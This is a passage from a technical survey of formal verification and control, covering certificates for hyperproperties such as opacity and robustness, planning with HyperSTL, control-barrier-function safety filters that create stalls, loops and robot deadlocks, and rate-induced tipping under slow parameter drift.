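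The problem is worst when "for some" comes before "for all". The helper must then choose without seeing the state of the opponent's copy and may not be able to tell which region is the threat. For formulas in which every "for all" comes before any "for some", Anand and colleagues allow separate certificates on separate paths if the automaton is deterministic, but still require a common certificate where a path forks. They search by trial and error for a combination of transitions that has a common certificate, and the number of combinations to try can grow exponentially with the size of the automaton.

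If the search finds no certificate, their algorithm returns "Inconclusive", which leaves open whether the property holds. The polynomial may have had too low a degree, the search may have tried the wrong transitions, or the helper may have needed information about the future. The general problem is undecidable on continuous states, so no algorithm can settle every case.

### The two case studies

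*Opacity* means that an observer can never be sure of a secret. In the first example a car carries cash, and its starting position is secret if it lies in the first unit of an eight-unit road. The state consists of the position $s$ and the velocity $v$, which change by

$$s' = s + v + \tfrac12 w, \qquad v' = v + w,$$

where the acceleration $w$ lies between −0.04 and 0.04. An intruder sees only the velocity, with a precision of 0.15. The requirement is that for every run from a secret position there be a run from a non-secret one whose velocity always stays within 0.15 of the first.

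Anand and colleagues found a quadratic certificate in four variables in about 35 seconds on a laptop processor. Their rule for the second car's acceleration is $w_2 = 0.983\,v_1^2 - v_2^2 + w_1$. As printed, this rule can give accelerations outside the permitted range. With $v_1 = 0.6$, $v_2 = 0.5$ and $w_1 = 0$, it gives about 0.10, above the limit of 0.04. The conclusion still holds because a simpler rule works. If the second car copies the first car's acceleration, $w_2 = w_1$, the difference between their velocities never changes, and $(v_1 - v_2)^2 - 0.0225$ is a certificate, at least while both cars remain on the modelled road.

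The second example concerns robustness to the starting state in the same heated room. The valve is now a little less than half open and closes slightly as the room warms. The nominal start is 21 °C, the nearby starts run from 20.5 to 21.5 °C, and the safe range is 20 to 25 °C. The search took about 19 seconds and produced a quadratic function of the two temperatures.

The formula proved in the paper requires both the run from 21 °C and every run from a nearby start to stay safe, although the paper describes it as requiring the nearby runs to stay safe only if the run from 21 °C does. Since 21 °C is itself one of the nearby starts, the formula just requires every run starting between 20.5 and 21.5 °C to stay safe, which involves no comparison between runs. The ordinary one-variable barrier certificate $(x - 20.5)(x - 22.5)$ proves this, because the range from 20.5 to 22.5 °C is invariant in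 this model.

A real comparison would also be easy here. Each step shrinks the difference between any two temperatures by about 5%, so $(x-y)^2 - 0.25$ proves that runs starting within half a degree of each other stay that close. The two examples show that the computation runs on small models, but they are weak evidence that it can find proofs that would be hard to find otherwise.

### Planning with HyperSTL

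*Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding one good run instead of proving something about all runs. The formulas begin with "for some run", and the method returns a sequence of inputs for that run. If every quantifier is "for some", the method solves a single optimisation problem on several copies of the system. If "for all" follows, it alternates between two searches. One finds a plan that works against a finite list of runs, and the other looks for a run that defeats the plan and adds it to the list. The method stops when no run defeats the plan, or when no plan works against the whole list.

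Their examples use a wheeled robot with limited speed and turning rate in a square of side 10. The robot has to collect packages from two warehouses and then deliver them.

- In the first, one of three destinations is secret. Four steps before the robot arrives there, another path that also completes the task must still lead somewhere else.
- In the second, there are four destinations, and three of them must remain plausible.
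- In the third, the requirement is the reverse. A drone that watches the robot must be able to predict its arrival in a critical region two steps ahead, so every rival run that looks the same up to then must also reach the region.

The third kind of requirement could matter for safety wherever machines have to anticipate each other without communicating. But the method covers only a limited time from a known starting state, with no disturbances. The alternation may never end if there are infinitely many possible inputs, so Zhao and colleagues limit the number of rounds. The result also depends on an exhaustive search for rivals, because an optimiser that stops at a local optimum could miss the rival that defeats the plan.

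### Random disturbances

Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Certificates Synthesis for A Class of Observational Properties in Stochastic Systems*, study what an observer with imprecise instruments can work out about a noisy system. *Detectability* requires that every run that looks the same to the observer as the actual run also end close to where the actual run ends. *Opacity* requires that at least one such run start or end outside the secret region. Both properties therefore compare the actual run with one other run, using "for all" in detectability and "for some" in opacity.

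The product's state combines the states of two copies of the system and an automaton. Random noise drives the first copy. An opponent chooses the second copy's disturbances if the requirement uses "for all", and a helper chooses them if it uses "for some". The certificate gives a lower bound on the probability that the requirement holds after a fixed number of steps.

Their example is $x' = 0.9x + w$, which starts between −2 and 2 and runs for ten steps, with noise of standard deviation 0.4, cut off at ±1.2. The observer sees $x^2$ with a precision of 0.5 and has to locate the final state to within 0.8. Because $x^2$ hides the sign of $x$, every run has a mirror image that produces the same observations, so the observer can succeed only if the final state is within 0.4 of zero. In simulation, the probability of success is 0.081, and the certificate guarantees at least 0.0409, about half that.

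Even this guarantee is incomplete, because Cui and colleagues checked the conditions on their neural network certificate only on a grid with 50 points per dimension. They found no violations at those points, but they did not check the states between them.

### Requirements that still lack a practical certificate

The best-covered requirements on continuous states are those with only "for all" quantifiers over two or three runs, in models with a few variables. They include limits on gain, closeness of neighbouring runs, and the consequences of a single failure. Handling them doubles the number of variables, as closure certificates also do.

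Long-run comparisons are harder. "Any two runs eventually stay within 0.1 of each other" is a persistence requirement on pairs. If the gap shrinks at every step, as in the multiplier with $a = 0.9$, a single function proves it. Without such a function, one could apply a closure certificate to the paired system, but it would depend on four copies of the state. For a system with ten variables, a polynomial certificate of degree 2 would then have 861 basic terms, compared with 66 for an ordinary barrier certificate. Blocking transitions isn't a good substitute, because it handles finitely many visits to a bad region as badly for pairs as for single runs.

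Formulas that mix "for all" and "for some" are practical only when the helper can answer step by step. A prophecy variable for a continuous system would have to store future values of a continuous input, which adds dimensions to a search that can already handle only a few. Formulas that start with "for some" and have no time limit still need a common certificate. Requirements that count runs, such as the limit on leaked bits, or average over them have no certificate of this kind either. For averages, sampling is more realistic.

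Designing a controller is harder still. When Anand and colleagues check a formula, the helper may use the state of the opponent's copy to choose an input, but a real controller has access only to the run taking place. The exception is a formula that begins with a single "for some" followed only by "for all", where the helper already has to choose without seeing the other runs. Design also requires searching for the controller and the certificate together, which is no longer a convex problem, so the standard solvers don't apply.

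## Analysis of closed loops: safety filters that stall, circle or diverge inside the safe set

A safety filter changes how a system moves, so it can create a hazard that the unfiltered system does not have. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, show this with a point in the plane that moves at whatever velocity its controller commands. The goal is the origin, and a disc of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3) is off limits. The controller tries to reduce

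$$V = 3x_1^2 + \tfrac12 x_2^2,$$

so it corrects horizontal errors six times as strongly as vertical ones. A point that starts above the disc moves quickly to the vertical axis, comes down onto the top of the disc at (0, 4.5) and stays there. It never enters the disc and never reaches the goal. In one of their simulations, even a start at (4, 4), well to the side, fails to reach the origin.

The system stalls at (0, 4.5) even though it is linear and the unsafe set is a single convex shape. This resting point is stable, so the system returns to it after a small push.

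Reis and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this stability. At the resting point, the gradients of $V$ and of the barrier $h = \tfrac12(\|x-x_c\|^2 - r^2)$, where $x_c$ is the disc's centre and $r$ its radius, point the same way, and here the gradient of $V$ is three times as large. The condition then requires the second derivatives of $V$ to exceed three times those of $h$ in every direction. As stated, it fails in their example, because the difference is $6 - 3 = 3$ along the edge of the disc but $1 - 3 = -2$ at right angles to it. However, only the direction along the edge matters, because the barrier condition already controls motion towards and away from the disc.

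### Where a filter creates a resting point

In that example, a single optimisation balances progress towards the goal against effort. Adding a safety filter to a finished controller can cause the same problem, and *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* gives an exact condition for it. The paper assumes that the nominal controller, without the filter, brings the system to the origin from every starting state, and that the origin lies strictly inside the safe set. It also assumes that at every safe state some command strictly satisfies the barrier inequality.

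Let $\tilde f(x)$ be the velocity under the nominal controller. If the controller sets the velocity directly and the filter treats all directions alike, a state $x_*$ other than the goal is a resting point of the filtered system exactly when

$$h(x_*) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde f(x_*) = \delta\,\nabla h(x_*) \ \text{ for some } \delta < 0.$$

The gradient $\nabla h$ points into the safe set, so a negative $\delta$ means that the nominal controller would drive the system straight out. The filter cancels this outward velocity, and no sideways velocity remains to carry the system along the edge. The general version replaces $\nabla h$ with $g\,G^{-1}g^{\top}\nabla h$, where $g$ describes how commands affect the state and $G$ describes how heavily the filter weighs changes to each command.

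These resting points can only lie on the edge of the safe set. While the filter is acting, it makes $\dot h = -\alpha(h)$. At rest $\dot h = 0$, so $\alpha(h) = 0$ and therefore $h = 0$.

A point steers to the origin with velocity $-x$ and must avoid a disc of radius 1 centred at (3, 0). The barrier function $h = \|x - (3,0)\|^2 - 1$ has gradient $2(x - (3,0))$. On the disc's edge, the gradient is parallel to $-x$ only at (2, 0) and (4, 0), where the edge meets the line through the origin and the disc's centre.

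- At (4, 0) the nominal velocity is $(-4, 0)$ and the gradient is $(2, 0)$, so $\delta = -2$ and the point is a resting point.
- At (2, 0) the nominal velocity is $(-2, 0)$ and the gradient is $(-2, 0)$, so $\delta = 1$. Here the nominal controller is already moving away from the disc, the filter does nothing, and the system continues to the goal.

Choosing a different barrier function for the same disc doesn't remove the resting point. With $h = \|x - (3,0)\| - 1$, the gradient at (4, 0) is half as long and $\delta$ becomes $-4$, still negative. The function $\alpha$, which determines how early the filter brakes, does not appear in the condition. The paper states in general that these resting points don't depend on $h$ or $\alpha$, so removing them requires a different nominal controller, safe set or filter weighting.

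### Saddles and traps

Although (4, 0) is a resting point, almost no trajectory ends there. Let $\varphi$ be the angle round the disc's centre, measured from (4, 0). On the edge, the filter removes the velocity into the disc, and the remaining velocity gives

$$\dot\varphi = 3\sin\varphi.$$

An angle of 0.001 radians grows to 1 radian in about 2.3 time units. Once the point has gone about 109° round the disc, its straight path to the goal is clear and the filter switches off. A displacement directly away from the disc shrinks, so the resting point is a *saddle*, which attracts in one direction and repels in another. Here only starts on the horizontal axis at or beyond (4, 0) lead to it. The paper notes that the starts leading to any planar saddle have zero area. A little noise is therefore enough to free the system, and the practical effect is usually a delay.

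A small change to the nominal controller can turn the saddle into a trap. Let the nominal velocity be $(-x_1, -k\,x_2)$, where $k$ is the strength of the sideways correction. Without the filter, this controller reaches the origin from every start for any positive $k$. With the filter, small angles near (4, 0) follow

$$\dot\varphi \approx (4-k)\,\varphi,$$

so the resting point is a saddle when $k$ is below 4 and stable when $k$ is above 4. For $k = 6$ the equilibrium condition has two more solutions, at (3.6, 0.8) and (3.6, −0.8), both with $\delta = -3$, and these are saddles. A point that meets the edge between them slides back to (4, 0) and stays. The same mechanism explains the trap that Reis and colleagues found, where the dividing value is 3 and the sideways correction is 6.

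These numbers agree with a theorem for planar systems in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*. If the unsafe set is bounded and connected, and each undesired resting point is either stable or a saddle, then there is one more saddle than there are stable points. The disc has one saddle when $k = 1$, and two saddles and one stable point when $k = 6$. If instead the safe set is closed, bounded and connected, there are as many saddles as stable points.

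This even number is zero whenever the safe set consists of all states where some Lyapunov function of the nominal controller is below a fixed level, because the filter then never has to act. It can be above zero even if the safe set is convex and contains no obstacles. In one of the paper's examples, the safe set is a disc of radius about 3.16 centred at (0, 2), and the goal is the origin, which lies inside it. The nominal controller brings the system to the origin from every starting point, but from some of them it first moves the system outwards. At (3, 3), on the edge, it commands the velocity (9, 3), which points directly out of the disc. The filter cancels this velocity, so the system stops at (3, 3), which is a stable resting point.

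Retuning does not always solve the problem either. For one linear system with a curved, non-convex obstacle, the paper shows that a stable resting point remains under every linear stabilising controller, though a nonlinear controller might avoid it.

All of this section's evidence for these effects comes from model equations, so it does not show how often machines in service stall or circle.

### Lines of resting points and endless loops

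Resting points do not have to be isolated. Another example in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* has two variables, with

$$\dot x_1 = -x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1 - 2x_2 + u,$$

and a safe set whose edge is flat, at $x_2 = 0$, between $x_1 = -2$ and $x_1 = -1$. Along this stretch every linear stabilising controller drives $x_2$ downwards, out of the safe set. The filter holds $x_2$ at 0, which also stops $x_1$. Every point of the stretch is therefore a resting point, and where the system stops depends on where it arrives. If a small push shifts it along the stretch, nothing brings it back.

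A filter can also create a limit cycle, an isolated closed trajectory that the system repeats forever. With $k = 6$ as before, rotating the disc about the horizontal axis produces a ball of radius 1 centred at (3, 0, 0), and the two saddles become a circle of radius 0.8 at $x_1 = 3.6$. The nominal controller now also turns the point about that axis at one radian per time unit. On the circle, the filter cancels the velocity into the ball and only the turning remains, so the point goes round once every 6.3 time units and never approaches the goal. The paper constructs a family of limit cycles that includes this one.

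This loop is unstable, however. A trajectory that starts slightly closer to (4, 0, 0) ends in that trap, and one that starts slightly further round the ball gets past and reaches the goal. The construction proves that a filter can turn a converging system into one with an endless loop, but it doesn't show many trajectories ending up circling.

In the plane, engineers can exclude limit cycles by choosing $\alpha(h) = a\,h$ with a sufficiently large slope $a$, if the unsafe set consists of finitely many connected pieces. The filter then acts only close to the boundary of the safe set, and elsewhere the nominal trajectories are unchanged. A closed loop would have to cross some of these trajectories, which is impossible because two trajectories of the same system can't cross. Every bounded trajectory must therefore converge to an equilibrium. A larger slope also makes the filter brake later and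 harder. The argument fails in three dimensions because a trajectory can pass over or under a loop. Increasing $a$ would not remove the circle on the ball, since $h = 0$ there and $\alpha(0) = 0$ for every slope.

### Variables that the constraint leaves free

A system can also obey its constraint while another variable grows without limit. Suppose that

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = u,$$

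and that the constraint is $x_2 \ge -1$. Without the constraint, a controller can bring $x_1$ back from any value by making $x_2$ negative enough. With it, $\dot x_1$ is at least $x_1 - 1$. From $x_1 = 2$, the variable passes 149 after five time units whatever the controller does, and every state on the way is permitted. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* proves that for every linear system with fewer commands than state variables, there is some constraint with this effect. If the edge of the safe set is bounded, as it is round a finite obstacle, a linear $\alpha$ with a large enough slope keeps the trajectories from any bounded region of starts bounded.

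In that example the constraint itself causes the growth. In Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, the way the filter enforces the constraint can also be at fault. One of their systems has

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = u, \qquad \dot x_3 = 3x_1 + x_2 + x_3,$$

with the constraint $x_1 \ge 0$. The unfiltered controller keeps $x_1$ above 0 in their simulation and brings the system to rest. The filter intervenes anyway, because $x_1$ approaches 0 faster than the barrier condition allows, and $x_3$ then grows without limit. In this run the filter prevented no violation and made a stable system diverge.

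The chosen barrier also keeps $2x_1 + x_2$ at or above 0. Adding $x_1 \ge 0$ gives $3x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, so $\dot x_3 \ge x_3$, and any positive $x_3$ at least doubles every 0.7 time units. A filter that brakes later could keep $x_3$ bounded from some of these starting states. But if $x_3$ ever exceeds $x_1$, no controller can both respect the constraint and keep $x_3$ bounded, because $x_3 - x_1$ grows at the rate $(x_3 - x_1) + 4x_1$.

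Choi and colleagues derive a general test from an older idea in control theory. Engineers call a system *minimum phase* if its other variables settle when the constrained quantity is held steady. This test needs adapting for filters, because a barrier condition lets the controller push the constrained quantity further into the safe set but limits how hard it can push the other way. For linear systems with a single command, this one-sided push cannot stabilise variables that would diverge by themselves, so the other variables must all settle without help. With $-x_3$ instead of $x_3$ in the last equation, they do, and the filtered system comes to rest.

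Nonlinear systems can pass the test with help from the controller, but passing only shows that some permitted commands keep everything bounded. Choi and colleagues simulate a pole on a moving cart, where the pole must stay within 60° of upright. The system passes the test, but a simple filter keeps the pole within this limit while the cart drifts away. Adding feedback to stabilise the cart fails when the barrier's rate parameter is 2 and works when it is 10, because the pole has to respond fast enough for the feedback to control the cart through it.

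Another option is to add a requirement on the cart's position and speed to the filter's optimisation. This worked in a version with a second motor that turns the pole. In general, the new requirement can conflict with the filter's existing one, and relaxing the new one to avoid the conflict would bring back the risk of drift. The analysis also assumes that the motors can carry out commands of any size, which no real motor can do.

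### Stable with the filter on, stable with it off

A filtered system switches between a nominal mode, with the filter inactive, and a filtered mode. Even if each mode is stable by itself, switching between them can be unstable. To see how, take these two systems:

$$\text{A:}\ \ \dot x_1 = -0.1x_1 - 10x_2,\ \ \dot x_2 = x_1 - 0.1x_2 \qquad \text{B:}\ \ \dot x_1 = -0.1x_1 - x_2,\ \ \dot x_2 = 10x_1 - 0.1x_2.$$

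Systems A and B each move along slowly shrinking ellipses. The ellipses are wide in A and tall in B, so a quarter turn in A leads from (0, 1) to (−3.0, 0), and a quarter turn in B then leads to (0, −9.1). Switching at every axis crossing therefore multiplies the distance from the origin by about nine every half turn, although either system left alone would come to rest.

Lawan, Carrasco and Su (2026), in *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)*, analyse a safety filter with this problem, using an example that Marchese and colleagues published in 2025. A weak spring connects two masses of 1 kg. The motor pushes one mass, and the constraint is that the other must not go below −0.01 m. Since the force reaches the constrained mass only through the spring, the barrier has several stages, all with the same rate $\alpha$. Both modes are stable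 for every positive $\alpha$. Starting with both masses at rest at 5 m, their simulations give three different outcomes:

| Rate $\alpha$ | Behaviour of the filtered system |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | settles after the filter acts once |
| 2 | keeps switching, with an oscillation that slowly dies away |
| 4 | diverges |

The system becomes unstable at about $\alpha = 3.25$. The constrained mass then swings further and further out on the permitted side, but it stays above its limit, so the barrier's guarantee still holds.

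One can rule out harmful switching by finding a single quadratic function of the state that decreases in both modes. If the system has such a function, no pattern of switching can make it grow. Lawan and colleagues show that, apart from exceptional cases, one exists exactly when

$$\operatorname{Re}\frac{p(i\omega)}{(i\omega + \alpha)^4} > 0 \quad \text{for every frequency } \omega,$$

where $p$ is the characteristic polynomial of the nominal mode, the polynomial whose roots give its rates of decay and oscillation. This form is for the two masses, and the general result covers linear systems with one linear constraint and no variables left over once the constrained quantity and its derivatives are known. The masses pass for $\alpha$ below 0.9138. Between there and 3.25 they fail the test but still settled in simulation, so failing doesn't prove instability.

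An engineer can choose a small $\alpha$ and accept earlier braking, or redesign the nominal controller. For $\alpha = 4$, Lawan and colleagues give a new controller with a proof of stability. They warn that fast barriers can require aggressive nominal control. At the starting position in the simulation, the original controller commands a force of 5 newtons on a 1 kg mass and the new one commands 6,400 newtons, far more than a small machine could deliver.

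In planar systems a larger slope excludes limit cycles, and a faster barrier stabilised the cart, but in the two-mass system a faster barrier causes the divergence. No single rule for tuning $\alpha$ therefore works for all filters.

### Robots that block each other

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt extended barrier functions to teams of robots in 2017 by giving each pair a barrier on the distance between them. If every robot satisfies the conditions for all its pairs, no two collide. The conditions do not guarantee that the robots reach their destinations, so the robots can deadlock, each standing still because the others block its way.

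A robot that moves only when commanded can always satisfy all these conditions at once, because standing still satisfies each one. Reis and Aguiar (2024) prove this for any number of barriers in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*. But the robot can also satisfy them by standing still forever, so the conditions can't exclude deadlock.

Suppose one robot has to go from (−3, 0) to (3, 0) and another from (3, 0) to (−3, 0), and they must stay at least 1 apart. Without the safety filter, each would head straight for its goal at a speed equal to the remaining distance. With the filter, they approach along the same line and stop at (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0). Each would otherwise move towards the other at speed 3.5, but the filter cancels both velocities completely. Nothing in the situation favours passing on the left or the right.

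The position of one robot relative to the other behaves like a single point steering round a disc, so the earlier analysis applies. If the line between the robots makes an angle $\varphi$ with the horizontal, the angle grows according to

$$\dot\varphi = 6\sin\varphi.$$

The standoff is therefore a saddle, and a small sideways error lets the robots turn round each other and pass. Three robots that meet at 120° angles on the way to opposite goals escape in a similar way, as the triangle they form starts to rotate.

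If the robots also correct sideways errors, as they would when following marked lanes, the standoff can become stable. With a sideways correction $k$ times as strong as the forward one, small angles follow $\dot\varphi \approx (7-k)\varphi$, so when $k$ exceeds 7, the robots return to the standoff after every small disturbance. Lanes also make exact head-on meetings common, so the saddle matters in a warehouse even though random starts almost never lead to it.

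### Remedies and their costs

Reis and Aguiar describe an earlier method that resolves some deadlocks by perturbing the constraints in the filter's optimisation. They point out that this may let the system leave the safe set if the deadlock occurs on the set's edge. A filter added to a finished controller creates its resting points on that edge, so the deadlocks above carry this risk. A larger required distance between the robots from the start could absorb the violation, but the robots would then need more space.

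Changing the nominal commands leaves the collision guarantee intact. If each robot's nominal command includes a small velocity to its own right, the two turn round each other even after an exact head-on approach. Both must follow the same convention, because if one keeps right and the other keeps left, they move sideways together and remain face to face. Robots that hold their lanes tightly need a larger sideways velocity. For $k = 10$ in the example, it must be at least 0.52 for each robot, about 15% of its forward velocity at the standoff.

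The designer can also reshape the controller so that traps become saddles. Reis and Aguiar call a controller's Lyapunov function *compatible* with the barriers if the combined controller has no stable resting point other than the goal. For the single disc, a filter has no trap when $k$ is below 4. Reis and Aguiar give conditions for compatibility when all the functions are quadratic and the system either is linear or moves only on command. They also give a controller that changes the shape of its Lyapunov function where necessary. The designer has to know the obstacles and give up some of the sideways correction, and saddles may remain.

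Other methods try to remove the resting points. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada rotate the Lyapunov function as the point approaches the obstacle, so that the function's slope never lines up with the barrier's. In their simulations, all trajectories then reach the origin. But Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, note that this method assumes, but does not prove, that its optimisation always has a solution. Their modification does not need this assumption. Controllers that balance progress against effort can also have undesired resting points inside the safe set, and the modification removes all of these. It also removes one type of resting point on the edge, but others there can remain.

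*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* notes from earlier work that, with a bounded obstacle, no continuous controller that sets its commands from the current state can both stay safe and reach the goal from every starting point. Paths from some starting points pass the obstacle on one side and paths from others pass it on the other side, so between them there must be starting points whose paths do neither. In the disc example with $k = 1$, adding a turning motion about the goal at 0.2 radians per time unit moves the saddle about 15° around the disc but does not remove it. Moving the saddle may still be worthwhile if exact head-on approaches are common and approaches from the new angle are rare.

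Two robots that meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass cannot resolve the deadlock by moving sideways. One robot has to back out, and deciding which one requires communication or a priority order fixed beforehand.

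## Models of slow drift: when each moment taken alone looks safe

The analysis of safety filters assumed that each system's equations were fixed. In practice the equations change too, because scale builds up in pipes, batteries age and the climate warms. A resting point that an engineer calculated last year may have since moved or disappeared.

In the mildest kind of drift, the resting point moves slowly inside the safe set and the system moves with it, as the temperature of the heated room does when limescale builds up in its heater.

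A resting point can also disappear when a parameter passes a threshold, which mathematicians call a *bifurcation*. Climate models show one in the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm surface water north and return cold water at depth. *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course* (2023) describes a simulation in which the flow of extra fresh water into the North Atlantic rose by 300 cubic metres per second each year. The circulation weakened gradually, then collapsed after 1,750 years, when the extra flow was about half a million cubic metres per second. During the century of the collapse, the flow grew by only about 6%. A set of forbidden states can describe this hazard if the threshold is known, because the parameter can be included in the state.

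*Rate-induced tipping* is harder to handle. A stable resting point exists at every value of the parameter, but the parameter changes too fast for the system to follow. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes this from bifurcations and from escapes caused by random noise. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, cite a model of peat soil that has a stable state at every fixed air temperature but releases a burst of carbon if warming exceeds a critical rate.

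### Small steps that add up

Drift can be a hazard without any collapse. Suppose a rule limits the change in a quantity to 0.01 per step. If every step is the full 0.01 in the same direction, the quantity changes by 10 in 1,000 steps. If each step is up or down at random, the quantity typically ends about 0.3 from where it started. The rule permits both histories because it only limits the difference between consecutive values.

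In the heated room, a fall of 1.25 °C over six months is about 0.00002 °C per five-minute step. A per-step limit strict enough to exclude this drift would also exclude ordinary warming, since the room warms by 0.07 °C in one step when it starts at 21 °C.

An absolute limit catches the drift if someone knows where to set it. The room's lower limit of 20 °C comes from what its occupants need, but many quantities have no such obvious limit.

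A limit relative to the start, such as "never more than 1 °C from the first day's resting temperature", can be expressed as an ordinary forbidden set if one extra state variable stores the starting value. It is a poor rule if the room was already too cold on the first day. Somebody also has to reset the stored value after a deliberate change, such as a new heater, and every reset permits another full degree of drift.

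A baseline that updates itself avoids the resets, but it also follows slow drift. Suppose that at each step the baseline moves 10% of the way towards the current reading, and an alarm sounds when the two differ by 0.5. If the reading rises by 0.01 per step, the gap levels off at 0.1, where the baseline rises as fast as the reading. The alarm never sounds, whether the total rise is 10 or 10,000. Only a drift faster than 0.05 per step would trigger it, so the rule limits only the speed of the drift. If the baseline instead moved 0.1% of the way at each step, the original drift would trigger the alarm after about 50 steps, but a legitimate jump of 5 would keep it sounding for more than 2,000 steps.

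A limit on the change per step also limits the total change over a fixed number of steps. If $x$ changes by at most 0.01 per step, the function $B(x,k) = |x - x_0| - 0.01k$ is at most 0 at every step $k$, so the total change stays below 5 for the first 499 steps. Certificates that depend on time take more computation to find. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) uses a separate function for each time step, which adds unknowns to the search, but in its benchmarks this consistently gave higher proven probabilities of safety than a single fixed function.

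### Keeping up with a moving resting point

Ashwin and colleagues use a model with one variable $x$ and a parameter $\lambda$ that rises at a steady rate $r$:

$$\dot x = (x+\lambda)^2 - \mu, \qquad \dot\lambda = r.$$

When $\mu = 1$, every fixed $\lambda$ gives a stable resting point at $x = -\lambda - 1$ and an unstable one at $x = -\lambda + 1$. The system returns to the stable point if it starts anywhere below the unstable one, but if it starts above, $x$ runs off to infinity in finite time. As $\lambda$ rises, both points move down together and stay 2 apart. Ritchie and Sieber compare this to a particle in a well that slides sideways without changing shape. The faster the well moves, the further the particle climbs up its side.

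Let $y = x + \lambda$ be the position relative to the moving well. Then

$$\dot y = y^2 - \mu + r,$$

so with $\mu = 1$ the system can keep up only while $r$ is at most 1. Suppose it starts at the stable resting point, $y = -1$. For $r = 0.9$ it settles near $y = -0.32$, trailing the resting point by a constant 0.68. For $r = 1.1$ the right-hand side is always at least 0.1, so $y$ never settles. It passes the unstable point at time 8 and reaches infinity after about 9 time units.

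The values of $x$ alone give almost no sign of this. In both systems, $x$ falls steadily until time 8, when it is about $-7.5$ in the system that keeps up and $-7.8$ in the one that doesn't. In the second system, $x$ then reverses and rises past 1 within one time unit. If $\lambda$ had stopped rising at any moment before time 8, this system would have returned to rest.

Tests with small disturbances overestimate the critical rate. Near its resting point the system recovers at rate 2, so a linear approximation predicts a lag of $r/2$. If this approximation held all the way to the unstable point, 2 units away, the system could follow the drift at any rate below 4. The true limit is 1 because, as Ashwin and colleagues explain, the attraction weakens further from the resting point. The limit is lower for a system that starts closer to the unstable point. For a start at $y = 0.5$, it is 0.75.

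### What a barrier has to include

Suppose the system starts at $x = -1$ with $\lambda = 0$, and every state with $x \ge 1$ is forbidden. For each fixed $\lambda \ge 0$, the function $B = x + \lambda$ is a valid certificate. It equals $-1$ at the stable resting point, is positive at every forbidden state, and falls at rate 1 where it equals 0. Each proof is correct for its fixed $\lambda$, but the system reaches the forbidden set when $r = 1.1$.

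If $\lambda$ moves, its motion adds $r$ to the rate of change of $B$, which is then $r - 1$ where $B = 0$. $B$ is therefore a certificate, as a function of $x$ and $\lambda$ together, for any $r$ up to 1, constant or varying. If $r$ is above 1 and the drift is endless, the system escapes, so no certificate can exist. The proof requires both including $\lambda$ in the state and limiting how fast it changes.

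A limit on the total change in $\lambda$ can replace the limit on its speed. If $\lambda$ stays between 0 and 2, then at $x = -1$ the rate of change of $x$ is $(\lambda-1)^2 - 1$, which is never positive. So $x$ never rises above $-1$, however fast $\lambda$ moves.

Knowing the whole course of the parameter can permit more than either limit. Ritchie and Sieber study a ramp on which $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 3 along an S-shaped curve, with $\dot\lambda = \epsilon\lambda(3-\lambda)$. Without noise, the system escapes only if $\epsilon$ exceeds 4/3. A barrier proves safety up to exactly that value. With $B = x + 1 + \lambda/3$, the rate of change where $B = 0$ is

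$$\dot B = \lambda(3-\lambda)\left(\frac{\epsilon}{3} - \frac{4}{9}\right).$$

| What is known about $\lambda$ | Barrier function | Proof works when |
|---|---|---|
| speed at most $r$, no limit on the total | $x + \lambda$ | $r \le 1$ |
| total rise at most $\Lambda$, any speed | $x + 1$ | $\Lambda \le 2$ |
| S-shaped ramp from 0 to 3 | $x + 1 + \lambda/3$ | $\epsilon \le 4/3$ |

At $\epsilon = 4/3$ the ramp briefly reaches a speed of 3, three times what the system could follow indefinitely.

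For larger models, *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems* describes a test that compares a gradual change with an instantaneous jump to the same final value. In the model above, a jump of less than 2 leaves the system on the safe side of the unstable point, and a slower rise of the same size is also safe. But *On Conditions for Rate-induced Tipping in Multi-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* (2018) shows that with several variables, rate-induced tipping can occur even if the system would settle at the new resting point after a jump from any earlier value to any later one.

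Slowing the change down is not always a practical remedy. In the ecological networks studied in *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (2023), tipping stopped only when the rate was almost zero. Slowing down can even cause tipping. *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin, 2026) gives an example in which the stable state disappears over a short range of the parameter and then comes back. A slow change keeps the system in that range long enough for it to fall into another state, which a fast change avoids.

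### A heated duct and an ocean circulation

Tony, Subarna and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental investigation on preconditioned rate induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system*, produced the effect in a laboratory. Air flowed through a one-metre duct past an electrically heated mesh. At high power, heat and sound reinforce each other and cause large oscillations, a problem also seen in rocket engines. When they raised the power slowly, the duct stayed quiet up to about 828 watts.

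The experimenters started 13.5% below the threshold and used loudspeakers to create a disturbance that would have died away at that power. They then switched the loudspeakers off and raised the power to 7% below the threshold in about 0.3 seconds. The disturbance shrank at first, then grew into a full oscillation. Without the loudspeakers, the same increase in power left the duct quiet, which suggests that the oscillation didn't come from crossing the threshold. This control was needed because the threshold varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of 31 watts, and 7% is only about 58 watts.

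At higher power, a smaller disturbance is enough to start the oscillation. In a simplified equation for this effect, the smallest disturbance that does so falls from 0.53 to 0.23 as the parameter rises. A disturbance that starts at 0.4 must therefore shrink below 0.23 before the parameter stops rising to avoid starting the oscillation, so the critical rate of increase depends on the initial disturbance.

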